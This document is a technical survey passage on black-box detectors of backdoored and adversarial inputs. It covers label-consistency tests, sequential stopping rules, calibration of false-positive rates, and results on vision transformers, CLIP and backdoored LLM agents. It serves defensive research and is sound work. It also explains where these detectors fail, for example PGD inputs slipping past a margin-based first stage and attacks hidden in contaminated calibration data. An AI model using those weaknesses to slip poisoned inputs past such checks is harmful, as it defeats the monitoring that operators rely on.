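A detector based on label consistency needs two settings, the number of perturbed copies and the strength of the perturbation. More copies reduce random variation in the score, but they don't help if the perturbation affects malicious and benign inputs alike. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below are for backdoored inputs, which keep their labels under perturbation more often than benign inputs do.

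### How errors fall as copies are added

Suppose each perturbed copy of a benign input keeps its label with probability 0.5, each copy of a backdoored input does so with probability 0.95, and the copies are independent. If the detector makes n copies and flags the input when at least k of them keep the label, the probability of a flag is

$$P(\text{flag}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

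Setting p to 0.5 gives the false-positive rate, and setting it to 0.95 gives the detection rate. If all five copies must agree, the rates are 0.5⁵ = 3.1% and 0.95⁵ = 77%.

| Copies | Agreements required | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 77% |
| 5 | 4 | 18.8% | 98% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 91% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 99% |
| 20 | 17 | 0.1% | 98.4% |
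| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 99.7% |

Moving from 5 of 5 to 9 of 10 to 16 of 20 improves both rates. Changing the cutoff without changing the number of copies cannot improve both.

The table also shows that the score is coarse. With n copies, the count can take only n + 1 values, which limits the choice of false-positive rates. Five copies allow a rate of 3.1% or 18.8% but nothing in between, and the only way to go below 3.1% is to flag nothing. With ten copies, an operator with a strict false-positive limit of 1% has to require all ten agreements, which reduces the detection rate from 91% to 60%.

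*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes the same limit for the confidence intervals that certify a classifier against adversarial inputs, and addresses it by using a random number to interpolate between neighbouring outcomes. A backdoor detector could do this by flagging every input with ten agreements and a random 92% of those with nine. That gives a false-positive rate of exactly 1% and a detection rate of 89%, but the same input might be flagged on one submission and not on the next.

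Agreement among a few copies is also weak evidence about a single input. If all $n$ copies keep the label, the true agreement rate is above $0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence, which is 0.55 for 5 copies, 0.74 for 10 and 0.86 for 20. Scores that use probabilities, such as STRIP's average entropy, are much finer-grained.

### Errors that more copies can't remove

Real benign inputs don't all keep their labels at the same rate. Suppose 2% of them never change label under the chosen perturbation, while the other 98% follow the model above. The false-positive rate is then 5.1% for 5 of 5, 3.1% for 9 of 10 and 2.6% for 16 of 20. Even with a thousand copies it would still be 2%, because the detector can't distinguish benign inputs that never change label from backdoored ones.

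In practice, the stubborn group can be much larger than 2%. Hou and colleagues measured a 73% false-alarm rate for SCALE-UP on images from the attacker's target class. If a tenth of the traffic belongs to that class, those images alone would add about 7 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate.

Consistency can also vary widely among benign inputs even when it averages 0.5. Suppose half of all benign inputs keep their labels 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Requiring 5 of 5 copies to agree then gives a false-positive rate of 30%, and requiring 16 of 20 gives 48%. The 20-copy test does worse because its cutoff is only 80% agreement, which inputs in the first group nearly always reach. So before choosing a number of copies, an operator should look at the distribution of consistency over benign inputs and not just its average.

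Gao and colleagues suggest choosing STRIP's number of copies, N, by watching the standard deviation of the entropy score over benign inputs. The operator increases N until the standard deviation stops falling noticeably. The reason this works is that the variance has two parts:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}$$

Here τ measures how much benign inputs differ from one another, and s measures how much the copies of one input differ. If τ is 0.19 bits and s is 0.3 bits, the standard deviation is 0.28 bits for 2 copies, 0.21 for 10 and 0.19 for 100, so most of the reduction comes from the first ten copies. The rule needs no triggered images, but for that reason it can't show whether the score separates them from benign ones. It only shows when more copies would barely reduce the standard deviation.

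Similar perturbations add less information than their number suggests. If the outcomes of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then n copies reduce the variance only as much as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.2, 20 copies give about as much information as 4 independent ones, and no number of copies gives more than 5 would. Fresh random noise avoids this problem because each draw is independent, but fixed transformations do not. Multiplying an image's pixels by 9 and by 11 produces nearly identical pictures if both push most pixels to their maximum, and repeating either query gives the same answer. Such redundancy may also be why TeCo does much better with a mix of corruptions than with noise alone.

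### Strong enough to change labels, but not all of them

The strength of the perturbation determines the two probabilities that the binomial calculation takes for granted. In this invented example, the detector makes ten copies at each of three strengths:

| Strength | Benign copies that keep the label | Backdoored copies that keep it | Agreements required | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
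|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 95% | 99% | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| Suitable | 50% | 95% | 8 | 5.5% | 99% |
| Too strong | 15% | 30% | 4 | 5.0% | 35% |

Even the strictest cutoff flags most benign inputs at the weak perturbation setting, and the strong setting destroys the trigger along with the rest of the input.

A backdoor detector should therefore disturb the image enough to change many benign labels while leaving the trigger intact. The defender can check the first condition on benign inputs. The second depends on a trigger the defender has never seen, so the defender can't find the best strength in advance. Testing several strengths, as both SCALE-UP and TeCo do, is a reasonable precaution.

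For adversarial inputs, the best strength is much lower, because copies of benign inputs should nearly always keep their labels. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of strength on handwritten digits by making 1,000 randomly altered copies of each image at three step sizes and counting the label changes.

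| Step size | Benign | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 14.8% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 19.3% | 27.1% |

They recommend the smallest step because it gives the highest ratio of adversarial to benign label changes. For FGSM, the ratio is 37 at step size 1 and 3 at step size 10. But a high ratio is less useful if changes are rare. If every FGSM image changed label at the average rate for step size 1, 61% of the images would keep their label in all ten copies.

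Digits are also an easy case. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest step changed the label of about a quarter of benign copies, compared with 62% of FGSM copies, so a step size chosen on one dataset may be useless on another.

It is easy to confuse the number of queries with the strength of the perturbation when reading published results. Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP improves as n increases and does best in most settings once n reaches 11. They describe this as a test of the number of multipliers, but elsewhere they use n for the multiplier itself, and 11 is the largest multiplier in their standard set. The result could therefore mean that SCALE-UP needs either more copies than the usual five or brighter ones.

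### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A detector that always makes 20 copies wastes most of them on easy inputs. If the first four copies of an image get four different labels, the other 16 are unlikely to matter. With Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, the detector makes one query at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

The test keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio between the two explanations. Under the probabilities used above, each copy that keeps the label adds ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64, and each copy that changes it adds ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30. Let α be the allowed false-positive rate and β the allowed share of missed backdoored inputs. The detector stops when the total reaches one of two limits:

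$$\text{flag at } \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{pass at } \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With α = 1% and β = 5%, the limits are 4.55 and −2.99. The detector flags an input once 8 copies have kept the label if none has changed it, 11 if one has, or 15 if two have. It passes the input if the second change comes within the first 4 copies, the third within the first 9, or the fourth within the first 13.

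The average number of queries is approximately the expected final total divided by the expected change per copy:

- For a benign input, the total changes by 0.5 × 0.64 − 0.5 × 2.30 = −0.83 per copy and ends at an average of 0.01 × 4.55 − 0.99 × 2.99 = −2.91. That takes about 3.5 copies.
- For a backdoored input, the total changes by 0.95 × 0.64 − 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.49 per copy and ends at an average of 0.95 × 4.55 − 0.05 × 2.99 = 4.18. That takes about 8.4 copies.

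These averages ignore overshoot, meaning that the total usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. Following every possible sequence of answers gives 4.8 copies for benign inputs and 9.8 for backdoored ones. In return, the error rates are better than the targets. The table compares this test with the smallest fixed test that meets both targets and with a two-stage compromise:

| Rule | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Average copies, benign | Average copies, backdoored |
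|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 14 copies, flag at 12 agreements | 0.65% | 97.0% | 14 | 14 |
| Make 5 copies; if at least 4 agree, make 15 more and flag at 16 of 20 | 0.46% | 97.6% | 7.8 | 19.7 |
| Wald's test | 0.65% | 98.0% | 4.8 | 9.8 |

Since nearly all traffic is normally benign, the fourth column matters most.

A detector can't save as many queries by checking several ordinary cutoffs along the way, because each check adds false alarms. If it flags an input at 5 of 5, 9 of 10 or 16 of 20, the total false-positive rate is 3.9%. The two-stage rule in the table avoids this because its first stage can pass inputs but not flag them.

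Voráček notes that Wald's test is optimal when both probabilities are known. A real detector has to guess them, and it can misclassify inputs that fit neither guess. A benign input that keeps its label 78% of the time leaves the test's running total unchanged on average, and the test flags it more than a third of the time. The test also always flags benign inputs that never change label, after exactly eight copies.

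A confidence sequence doesn't require a guess about malicious inputs. It gives a range for the true label-keeping rate after every query, and the ranges are all valid at once, so the detector can stop after any query. Voráček builds one by placing imaginary bets against every possible rate and discarding each rate once the bets against it have won enough money. He used it to decide whether CIFAR-10 images were certifiably safe from adversarial changes up to a given size. The standard procedure takes 100,000 noisy copies per image. For the smallest size tested, an earlier method with up to four stages averaged 1,976 copies and 0.13 seconds, while the betting method averaged 531 copies and 0.05 seconds.

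*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes a simpler scheme for the same problem. The scheme makes a small first batch of noisy copies of an image, roughly estimates how often the label stays the same, and then chooses how many more copies that image needs.

### Sequential tests for adversarial inputs

Early stopping saves fewer queries when the threat is adversarial inputs, because benign inputs are then the slower ones to identify. Their labels hardly ever change, and each unchanged copy is only slight evidence that an input is benign. For the digit classifier above, assume that both error limits are 5% and that every image changes label at its group's average rate. Wald's formula then gives about 61, 34 and 38 copies for a benign image at step sizes of 1, 5 and 10, and about 20, 21 and 28 for an FGSM image. A filter that mostly receives benign images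 would therefore need the fewest copies at a step size of 5, despite the lower ratio at that step.

Wang, Sun and colleagues built a label-only detector, nMutant, around Wald's test. In one setting on handwritten digits, it caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner images after an average of 5 copies and 62% of FGSM images after 27. It passed 98% of benign images after 58. On CIFAR-10 it caught only about 56% of Carlini–Wagner images. Wang, Sun and colleagues report an overall average of 33 copies for digits, but that average gives benign images no more weight than each kind of misclassified image, so a filter with mostly benign traffic would need more copies per image.

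The reported counts also don't follow from the published settings. In the setting just described, the test compares label-change rates of 0.17% and 0.51%, which are so close that an image would need about 860 copies in a row with no label change to pass at the stated 5% error limits, not the reported 58. If the software stopped earlier than the formula allows, the error limits don't hold. Anyone who reuses the method should recalculate the query budget.

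A follow-up, *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018), perturbs the model instead of the input, which a defender with only black-box access can't do. It makes many slightly altered versions of the network, keeps those with at least 90% of the original accuracy, and measures how often their labels for an input differ from the original network's label.

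### Delay, computation and price

The number of queries affects how long a user waits, how much work the hardware does and how much a hosting firm charges, often for each call or each unit of text. These don't rise together. Processing many copies at once can keep the wait short, but the hardware still has to process every copy, and the firm may still charge for each one.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on a traffic-sign model, varying the number of blended copies of each input from 2 to 100, and found that 10 were enough to separate all the triggered images from all the benign ones. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds. The ten copies added 6.125 milliseconds, 0.1 for blending the images and the rest for classifying them. If the filter runs after the ordinary prediction, the total time is therefore 2.3 times as long, although the model classifies 11 times as many images. With 100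 copies, it would classify 101 times as many.

SCALE-UP added only about 5% to the delay when Guo and colleagues sent its copies of the input through the model in one batch, even though the model had to classify five extra images. The batch probably took so little extra time because one small CIFAR-10 image leaves most of a graphics processor idle. A larger model or a busy server would leave less spare capacity.

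TeCo needs up to 75 extra queries per image, one for each of 15 corruptions at five severities. It stops increasing a corruption's severity once the label changes, so an image whose label first changes at severity 3 under every corruption takes 45.

Limiting the maximum severity is the obvious way to reduce this. Liu, Li and colleagues tried every limit from 1 to 5 and averaged the resulting AUROCs. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, the average was 0.918 and the limit made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, the average was 0.884, with a standard deviation of 0.055. The AUROC at full severity was 0.920, so at least one lower limit must have done clearly worse.

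The good results at low severity are surprising because a limit of 1 leaves very little information in the score. At that limit, each corruption either changes the label or doesn't. The standard deviation is the same whether 3 or 12 of the 15 corruptions change the label, so 15 queries can produce only eight different scores.

The most recent timings come from *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested backdoor detectors on vision transformers, the type of network that now processes images in most multimodal models. BadViT and TrojViT are attacks on image classifiers, and BadCLIP is an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each cell gives the time per image on one RTX 4090 graphics processor, followed by the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

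| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 2.51 s (78%, 62%) | 4.29 s (55%, 52%) | 1.84 s (99%, 40%) |
| SCALE-UP | 0.025 s (89%, 31%) | 0.026 s (85%, 42%) | 0.070 s (92%, 65%) |
| PatchProc | 0.669 s (91%, 18%) | 0.693 s (88%, 21%) | 0.826 s (87%, 27%) |
| DetectViT | 0.012 s (100%, 1.6%) | 0.013 s (91%, 5.9%) | 0.016 s (100%, 0.2%) |

PatchProc alters small patches of the image and checks whether the label changes. DetectViT uses the network's attention weights, which show what parts of the image the network relies on, so a black-box defender can't use it. Most of DetectViT's running time is a single pass through the model, which makes it a useful baseline for comparing the running times of the other methods.

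By that measure, queries can't account for most of TeCo's running time on the BadViT model. Even 75 separate passes at 0.012 seconds each would take 0.93 seconds, well under TeCo's total of 2.51. Huang and colleagues attribute the slowness to the image corruptions themselves, such as blurring. Faster image-processing code would therefore help TeCo more than a faster interface to the model. SCALE-UP, which only multiplies pixels, took about twice as long as one pass on the two classifiers and four times as long on CLIP, far more than the 5% extra measured on CIFAR-10.

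None of the three label-based detectors had an acceptable false-positive rate. TeCo was by far the slowest, and it performed close to chance on TrojViT. More queries wouldn't help if its perturbations don't separate images with these triggers from benign ones.

For language models, the delay depends on how much text the model has to read and write. For BEAT, which adds a fixed harmful request to the user's input, *Probe before You Talk* reports that sampling ten responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 2.78 seconds one at a time and 0.67 seconds in a batch. BEAT needs only the first ten tokens of each response, and it can generate the responses to the harmful request alone in advance. All ten samples also start from the same text, which the model can process once, whereas a detector that paraphrases the input ten times has ten different texts to process.

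A hosted interface may not accept batches, but a defender can usually send several requests at the same time. Suppose every call takes 0.2 seconds and parallel calls don't slow one another down. For a benign input, the three rules compared earlier would then cost:

| Rule | Calls, including the original | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 copies at once | 15 | 0.20 s |
| 5 copies, then 15 more if needed | 8.8 | 0.24 s |
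| Wald's test, one copy at a time | 5.8 | 0.96 s |

Wald's test costs the least but is the slowest, so it suits a service that is billed per call and can tolerate delay, such as overnight screening of uploaded documents. The two-stage rule seems a better default for interactive use, since it avoids 40% of the calls and adds only 0.04 seconds on average.

### Using one query to decide which inputs get the full test

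Confidence, margin and entropy require no extra queries if the interface returns probabilities, so a detector can use them to select which inputs to perturb. In an invented example for adversarial inputs, the detector runs a 20-copy noise test only on inputs with a small margin, which include 10% of benign inputs and 95% of adversarial ones. The average number of extra queries per benign input falls from 20 to 2. If the noise test catches 90% of the adversarial inputs it receives, the overall detection rate is 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86%.

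The false-positive rate is harder to predict. A noise test that flags 5% of all benign inputs may flag 30% of those with small margins, because many of them are close to a decision boundary. If 10% of benign inputs have small margins, the combined rate would be 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, not 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so an operator has to measure the two stages together.

The second stage can catch only attacks that the first sends to it. Strong iterative attacks such as PGD can produce more confident outputs than benign images do, so a first stage that forwards only inputs with small margins would miss them. Running the full test on a random few per cent of the remaining inputs would give the operator some chance of noticing such attacks.

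For backdoored inputs, the detector would run the full test on high-confidence outputs, which saves fewer queries because most benign outputs may be confident too. If 60% of benign inputs exceed the cutoff, the average falls only from 20 queries to 12. A filter for both threats could also use the first answer to choose the perturbation, applying weak noise when the margin is small and a strong perturbation when the output is very confident. PGD images would still be a problem because their high confidence would send them to the backdoor test, where a label that changes easily counts as benign.

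*Isolate Trigger* (2025) screens for backdoored images with a fast test called Steps, then runs a slower test called DMS only on the images Steps flags. On a face-recognition dataset, Steps took 0.53 seconds per image and DMS took 541 seconds. If Steps flagged 1% of images, the average would be about 5.9 seconds per image, with DMS accounting for more than 90% of that time. Each flagged image would still take about nine minutes.

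## Setting the threshold and measuring the detector

A detector needs a cutoff as well as a score. The defender usually has no malicious examples, so they have to set the cutoff using benign inputs. The procedure is the same for adversarial and backdoored inputs, except for which end of the scale is suspicious. Most of the evidence below concerns backdoored inputs.

### Taking the cutoff from benign scores

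1. Collect n benign inputs that resemble the expected traffic. These form the calibration set.
2. Score each one exactly as the detector will score live inputs, with the same model, perturbations and number of copies.
3. Choose a false-positive rate α.
4. Sort the scores from most to least suspicious and use the k-th as the cutoff, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.
5. Flag an input only if its score is more suspicious than the cutoff.
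6. Run the detector on fresh benign inputs, ideally collected later, and count the alerts.

With 500 calibration inputs and α = 1%, α(n + 1) is 5.01, so the cutoff is the fifth most suspicious score. If the true false-positive rate is 1%, 1,000 fresh inputs should produce about 10 alerts. Anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising, but 30 would suggest that the calibration inputs don't resemble the new ones.

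The "+ 1" in step 4 comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method whose guarantees hold for small samples and for any distribution of scores.

### Why a 1% rate needs at least 99 benign inputs

Suppose the calibration set contains 99 benign inputs. A new benign input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 1% chance of being the most suspicious. A detector that flags only inputs more suspicious than all 99 therefore has a false-positive rate of 1%. With 50 calibration inputs, the same rule gives a rate of 1 in 51, or about 2%, and the only stricter option is to flag nothing. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the general limit as 1/(n + 1) for n calibration inputs, so a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 benign inputs.

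The 1% false positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn, and a particular set can give a higher rate. The true rate exceeds 2% if none of the 99 calibration inputs comes from the most suspicious 2% of benign traffic, which happens with probability 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. With 999 inputs, the probability that the true rate exceeds 2% falls to about 0.5%.

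Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, prove a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use. Their cutoff keeps the false-positive rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$\alpha > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For δ = 5% and the default of 1,000 benign inputs, this covers only rates above 4.3%. Covering a rate of 1% would take about 18,400 benign inputs.

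The requirement is so high because the proof bounds the error at every possible cutoff at once, although a detector uses only one. If the detector flags only inputs more suspicious than all n calibration inputs, its true false-positive rate exceeds 1% with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. However, the average false-positive rate at this cutoff is only 0.33%, so the detector will miss more malicious inputs than it would at a cutoff with a 1% rate.

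The theorem applies to any score that takes continuous values, including black-box ones such as STRIP's average entropy, although Xian and colleagues built their own detector on the model's internal features. It doesn't guarantee a detection rate, and they argue that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the backdoored inputs. For example, they measured an AUROC of 0.39 for STRIP against WaNet on CIFAR-10. A conformal cutoff would still keep STRIP's false positive rate to 1% there but would probably catch very few triggered images.

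*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) proves the opposite guarantee, a limit on the share of poisoned samples that pass as benign. The defender needs a reference set of poisoned samples from the same attack to get this guarantee.

A defender can add a conformal cutoff to any black-box detector, because calibration needs only the scores. The cutoff may be of little use with SCALE-UP, whose score takes only six values. If 1% or more of the calibration images keep their label in all five copies, the cutoff is the maximum score and the detector flags nothing.

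### What exchangeability demands

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration inputs and the new benign input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption covers only benign inputs, so it does not depend on what malicious inputs look like. It can still fail in several ways.

Near-duplicates are one problem, because ninety-nine frames from a single video contain little more information than one frame and may look nothing like the next user's video. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which detects backdoors in agents that operate phone apps, splits its benign examples by app so that no app appears in both the fitting set and the calibration set.

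A defender can also break exchangeability by using the same inputs to build the score and to set its cutoff. *IDEA* is an extreme case. It measures how far the agent's internal state lies from the benign average. The state contains 2,048 numbers, more than the number of examples used to fit the distance measure, so every fitting example gets exactly the same distance, and a cutoff taken from those examples would be meaningless. A black-box defender who estimates class averages or weights for combining scores should likewise estimate them on benign inputs that aren't used to set the cutoff.

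### STRIP's normal approximation

Gao and colleagues set STRIP's cutoff by assuming that benign entropies follow a normal distribution. They estimate its mean and standard deviation, then take the percentile that matches the chosen false-positive rate. For handwritten digits with a square trigger, the mean was 0.196 bits and the standard deviation 0.074. The lowest 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean, so the cutoff should be

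$$0.196 - 2.326 \times 0.074 \approx 0.024$$

Gao and colleagues print 0.026, and at that cutoff STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered digits. Their text claims that a 1% false-positive rate always kept misses below 1%, which this result contradicts. The table compares some of their cutoffs with those from the formula:

| Dataset and trigger | Nominal false-positive rate | Calculated cutoff | Published cutoff | Triggered images missed |
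|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 3% | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.75% |
| MNIST, square | 2% | 0.044 | 0.046 | 1.1% |
| MNIST, square | 1% | 0.024 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 2% | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0% |
| MNIST, heart | 1% | 0.024 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.0057 | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small pattern | 0.5% | 0.197 | 0.20 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small pattern | 0.5% | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0% |

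Most of the differences are small. The exception is the heart trigger at 2%, where the published cutoff matches a rate of 3%.

The approximation fails at very low target rates. For the square trigger, a target of 0.05% puts the cutoff at 0.196 − 3.291 × 0.074 = −0.048 bits. Entropy can't be negative, so the detector would flag nothing. Gao and colleagues note the problem and leave that rate out. The fitted curve places 0.4% of benign digits below zero, so any target under 0.4% also gives a negative cutoff.

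Ranking the benign scores sets a threshold without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Flagging only 0.05% of benign inputs this way requires 1,999 calibration inputs. Gao and colleagues scored 2,000 benign digits, just enough to use the lowest benign entropy as the cutoff. If a defender has only 50 inputs and fits a normal curve, the estimate of the 1% point depends on the assumed shape of a tail that the defender has barely observed.

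### TeCo's fixed threshold

TeCo scores an image by how unevenly it withstands 15 kinds of corruption. Liu, Li and colleagues tried flagging every image scoring above 1, a threshold that requires no benign data. Average accuracy was about 79%, although TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943. The test sets contained nearly equal numbers of benign and triggered images, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

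These are the results for convolutional networks, averaged over the attacks:

| Dataset | AUROC | Accuracy at the best threshold | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 92.0% | 85.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.940 | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.920 | 90.4% | 77.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.969 | 96.6% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.966 | 96.5% | 76.1% |

Of the datasets, Tiny ImageNet gives TeCo the highest AUROC but the lowest accuracy at the fixed threshold of 1. TeCo's scores rank the images very well, but separating benign from triggered images requires a different threshold.

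Liu, Li and colleagues label the middle column "F1 score", the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of alerts that are real), but the numbers appear to be accuracies. For STRIP on CIFAR-10, they report a best F1 of 0.526 against several attacks. Flagging all 19,000 test images, 9,000 of which were triggered, would give a higher F1 of 0.643. The reported value equals the accuracy of flagging nothing, 10,000/19,000. Several of their other tables also list identical F1 and accuracy figures.

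A result reported at the best threshold overstates how ready a detector is for use, whatever the metric. Liu, Li and colleagues picked the threshold separately for each attack after seeing which images had triggers. A defender can't do that, and it raised their results by about 15 percentage points on average.

When Liu, Li and colleagues used the average score of ten benign images as the threshold, accuracy rose to about 90%. An average is still a poor substitute for a quantile because it doesn't correspond to any chosen false-positive rate. If benign scores were spread symmetrically, half of them would be above the average.

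### When almost every alert is false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. A million inputs then include 100 malicious ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign inputs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.94%) are correct.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are malicious,

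$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

| Share of inputs that are malicious | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 49% |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes the detector still catches 95% of malicious inputs at a much stricter cutoff. Setting that cutoff would also require at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

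Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still has no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. Anti-virus developers do have a rough standard. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) reports that experts put the tolerable rate at about 1 in 10,000 or lower.

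Most published tests resemble the first row of the table. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations in a related field, where planted instructions redirect an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector in their own tests had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. Its precision varied from 0.039 to 0.117 when only the share of benign samples that resembled attacks was changed.

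AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are, and it also gives equal weight to false-positive rates that nobody would accept. In an invented example, two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.95:

- The first ranks 90% of malicious inputs above every benign one and scores the other 10% at random. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 90%.
- The second ranks 5% of benign inputs above every malicious one and gets the rest right. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches nothing.

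A backdoor detector could realistically produce the second pattern if some benign images never change label. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC for adversarial images because it avoids picking a threshold, but they warned that it isn't ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. A test should therefore also report the detection rate at a false-positive rate the operator would accept. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports it at a 5% false-positive rate, with thresholds fitted to between 20 and 100 benign examples. The minimum for that rate is 19.

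The names of the error rates also cause confusion. Gao and colleagues use "false acceptance rate" for the share of triggered inputs that pass the detector, while Liu, Li and colleagues seem to use it for the share of benign inputs that the detector flags.

### Which malicious inputs to count

An image can contain a trigger and still get its correct label. Passing such an image does no harm, but it counts as a miss if the evaluation treats every triggered image as an attack.

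Whether to count failed triggers when measuring the detector matters most for weak backdoors. Guo and colleagues poisoned only 0.4% of the training data in a BadNets attack, and fewer than 70% of triggered images got the attacker's label. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 on the images that did and above 0.8 on all triggered images. A rough calculation suggests that the failed triggers account for the gap. If 70% of triggers succeed with an AUROC of 0.95 and the failures look exactly like benign images to the detector, the overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

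Successful attacks are the better test of a detector, for both adversarial and backdoored inputs. Kou and colleagues count only the steps on which the agent carried out the attacker's action, which for one attack was 858 of 1,000. Results should also include the attack success rate, because the operator ultimately cares about the share of attacks that both succeed and evade the detector. If 70% of attacks succeed and the detector catches 90% of those, that share is 7%.

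### Separate thresholds for each class

An overall false-positive rate of 1% can hide a much higher rate in one class. If there are ten equally common classes and all the false positives fall in one of them, the detector flags 10% of that class's benign inputs. SCALE-UP is at risk of this because its benign scores vary by class.

A defender can repeat the calibration for each class, but a 1% rate then needs at least 99 benign inputs per class, or 990 for ten classes and 99,000 for 1,000 classes. The 100 images per class that Guo and colleagues used to adjust their scores would be just enough. They grouped those images by true class, but only the predicted class is available when the detector is running. The defender should therefore group calibration inputs by predicted class so that the conformal guarantee holds within each group.

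Separate thresholds for each class may not help much in the attacker's target class. Every successful triggered input gets that label, so that class's threshold alone decides whether the detector catches it. Hou and colleagues found that SCALE-UP flagged more than half of the benign images in the target class. Lowering that to 1% would require a much higher cutoff, which could also let the triggered images through. *RPP* (2026), which in principle either a white-box or a black-box defender could use instead, has the same constraint because it also takes its cutoff from the scores of a small benign set.

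RPP is meant for models trained on unbalanced data, where some classes have far more examples than others. The imbalance shifts the benign scores, but the cutoff shifts with them, so the overall false-positive rate should stay near its target.

### Drift and clean models

A cutoff goes out of date when benign inputs change, for example when a road-sign camera first records snow. The simplest way to notice is to track the share of inputs that the detector flags. If it rises from 1% to 3%, either the benign inputs have changed or an attack is under way, and someone has to look at the flagged inputs to find out which.

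The hosting firm may also change the model without notice. A defender can check for this by regularly rescoring the same benign inputs. If their scores shift by more than random perturbations can explain, the cause is a change in the model rather than in the traffic.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar failure in a detector that inspects a model's weights. Two clean models scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The original false-positive rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe.

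Recalibrating on recent traffic fixes drift, but that traffic may contain attacks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration inputs are triggered and have the 20 most suspicious scores. The 1% cutoff is then the tenth of those scores, so the detector will miss about half of similar triggered inputs and flag almost no benign ones. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination usually reduces both false alarms and detection. If the malicious inputs look less suspicious than benign ones, contamination can raise the false-positive rate.

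A backdoor detector should also be tested on a clean model, where every alert is false. TeCo raised many false alarms on a clean traffic-sign model because its thresholds had been set on backdoored ones. Calibrating on the model in use would avoid that error, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest using the error to diagnose models, since flagging a very high share of benign images would indicate a clean one. That requires a threshold set on comparable backdoored models, which most defenders won't have.

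### Combining scores without adding false alarms

Suppose an operator runs a noise test for adversarial inputs and a scaling test for backdoored ones, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the operator flags every input that fails either test, the combined false-positive rate is between 1% and 2%, depending on how often both tests flag the same benign inputs. With ten such tests, the combined rate could reach 10%.

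Setting each of the two tests to 0.5% keeps the total at or below 1%, but this needs at least 199 calibration inputs and is too strict if the false alarms overlap. The operator can instead merge the scores and calibrate the result once:

1. For each test, find the share of benign inputs that are at least as suspicious as the new input.
2. Take the smaller of the two shares as the combined score.
3. Compute the same combined score for a separate set of benign inputs and take the cutoff from those.

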